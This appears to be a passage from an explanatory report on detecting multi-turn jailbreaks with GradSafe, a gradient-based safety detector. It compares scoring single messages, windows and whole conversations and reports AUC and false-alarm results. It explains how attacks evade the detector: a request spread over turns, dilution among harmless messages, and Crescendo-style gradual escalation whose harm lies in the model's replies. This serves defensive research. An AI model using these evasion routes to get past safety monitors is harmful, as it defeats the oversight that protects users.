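TRACE defends against harmful requests, but it is unclear how well it would prevent toxic replies. A user who trades increasingly rude jokes with a chatbot may have no harmful goal for TRACE's assessment to detect. The cautious option could still help if the model used it to stay friendly without joining in, but the model would probably need training on such conversations.

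### One message, a few messages or the whole conversation

A detector that checks user messages can score each one separately, a few consecutive messages at a time, or the whole conversation at once. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, compared these options using GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts.

GradSafe works from gradients, which show how small changes to a model's parameters would affect its prediction of a given text. The detector places the word "Sure" after the user's text, as if the model were about to agree, and calculates the gradient for that answer. Unsafe requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction. The score for a text x is

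S(x) = cos(g(x), g_unsafe)

where g(x) is the gradient for that text and g_unsafe is the average gradient for a set of known unsafe prompts. A score of 1 means that the two point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The model doesn't have to generate a reply, so the detector can stop a request before anything harmful exists.

Each way of dividing the conversation leads to different errors:

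- **Each message separately:** The conversation gets the highest score of any message. The detector can miss a request that is spread over several messages, and a long conversation gives it more chances to raise a false alarm.
- **A sliding window:** The detector scores every run of, say, three consecutive messages and keeps the highest score. It can connect messages that are close together, but not a final question with a set-up from ten turns earlier.
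- **The whole conversation:** All the user's messages go into one score. Nothing is cut off, but a single harmful message may be hard to detect among many harmless ones.

A simplified calculation shows how this dilution could work. Suppose a harmful message adds a gradient of length 1 in the unsafe direction, and each of k harmless messages adds one of length 1 at right angles to it and to the others. The score for the combined text is then

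1 / √(1 + k)

The harmful message scores 1 on its own, 0.58 with two harmless messages and 0.33 with eight. Real gradients don't add up this neatly, but the example shows why more context can make an attack harder to detect.

Sheta and colleagues first tested their detector on 537 human-written jailbreak conversations and 183 harmless ones that a language model had written about subjects such as cooking and travel. With a three-message window, the detector had an AUC of 0.98. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they replaced the synthetic conversations with 2,000 real ones from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs, the AUC fell to 0.76.

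The effect on false alarms was much worse. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Raising the threshold until it flagged only 10% of real conversations would have caught just 40% of the attacks.

Real users ask ambiguous questions, write emotionally and discuss sensitive subjects, all of which can trigger a detector. The synthetic conversations were also shorter, which probably made the first test easier. Some of the false alarms may have been justified, because the WildChat sample included a few conversations with jailbreak templates. Even so, a needless-refusal rate measured on tidy test conversations may be far too low. The 0.3% for Xu and colleagues' best filter came from friendly test chats, so it may also be too low.

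The next table shows the AUC for each way of scoring. The harmless examples are always the WildChat conversations. Crescendo is an automated attack that starts with innocent questions and escalates gradually. The table includes only the 149 Crescendo conversations in which the attack succeeded.

| Text scored | Llama 3.1 8B, human attacks | Llama 3.1 8B, Crescendo | Qwen2.5 7B, human attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
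| Each message | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Two-message window | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Three-message window | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Whole conversation | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

For the human attacks on Llama, scoring less context at a time worked better, as dilution would predict. The gap was wider in conversations with at least seven user messages, where scoring each message separately gave an AUC of 0.86 and scoring the whole conversation gave 0.74. On Qwen, scoring the whole conversation worked best, but no method did much better than guessing. Dilution can't be the only factor, and a window size chosen for one model may be wrong for another.

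The Crescendo results are the most worrying for defences against late-turn attacks, because successful attacks usually scored lower than harmless conversations when the detector combined messages. The attacker's questions were polite and formal, and the harmful material appeared mainly in the model's replies, which this detector does not read.

A toxicity filter doesn't need that restriction. An insult does no harm until the user sees it, so the filter can run after the reply is drafted and check the draft alongside the conversation, as Xu and colleagues' filter does.
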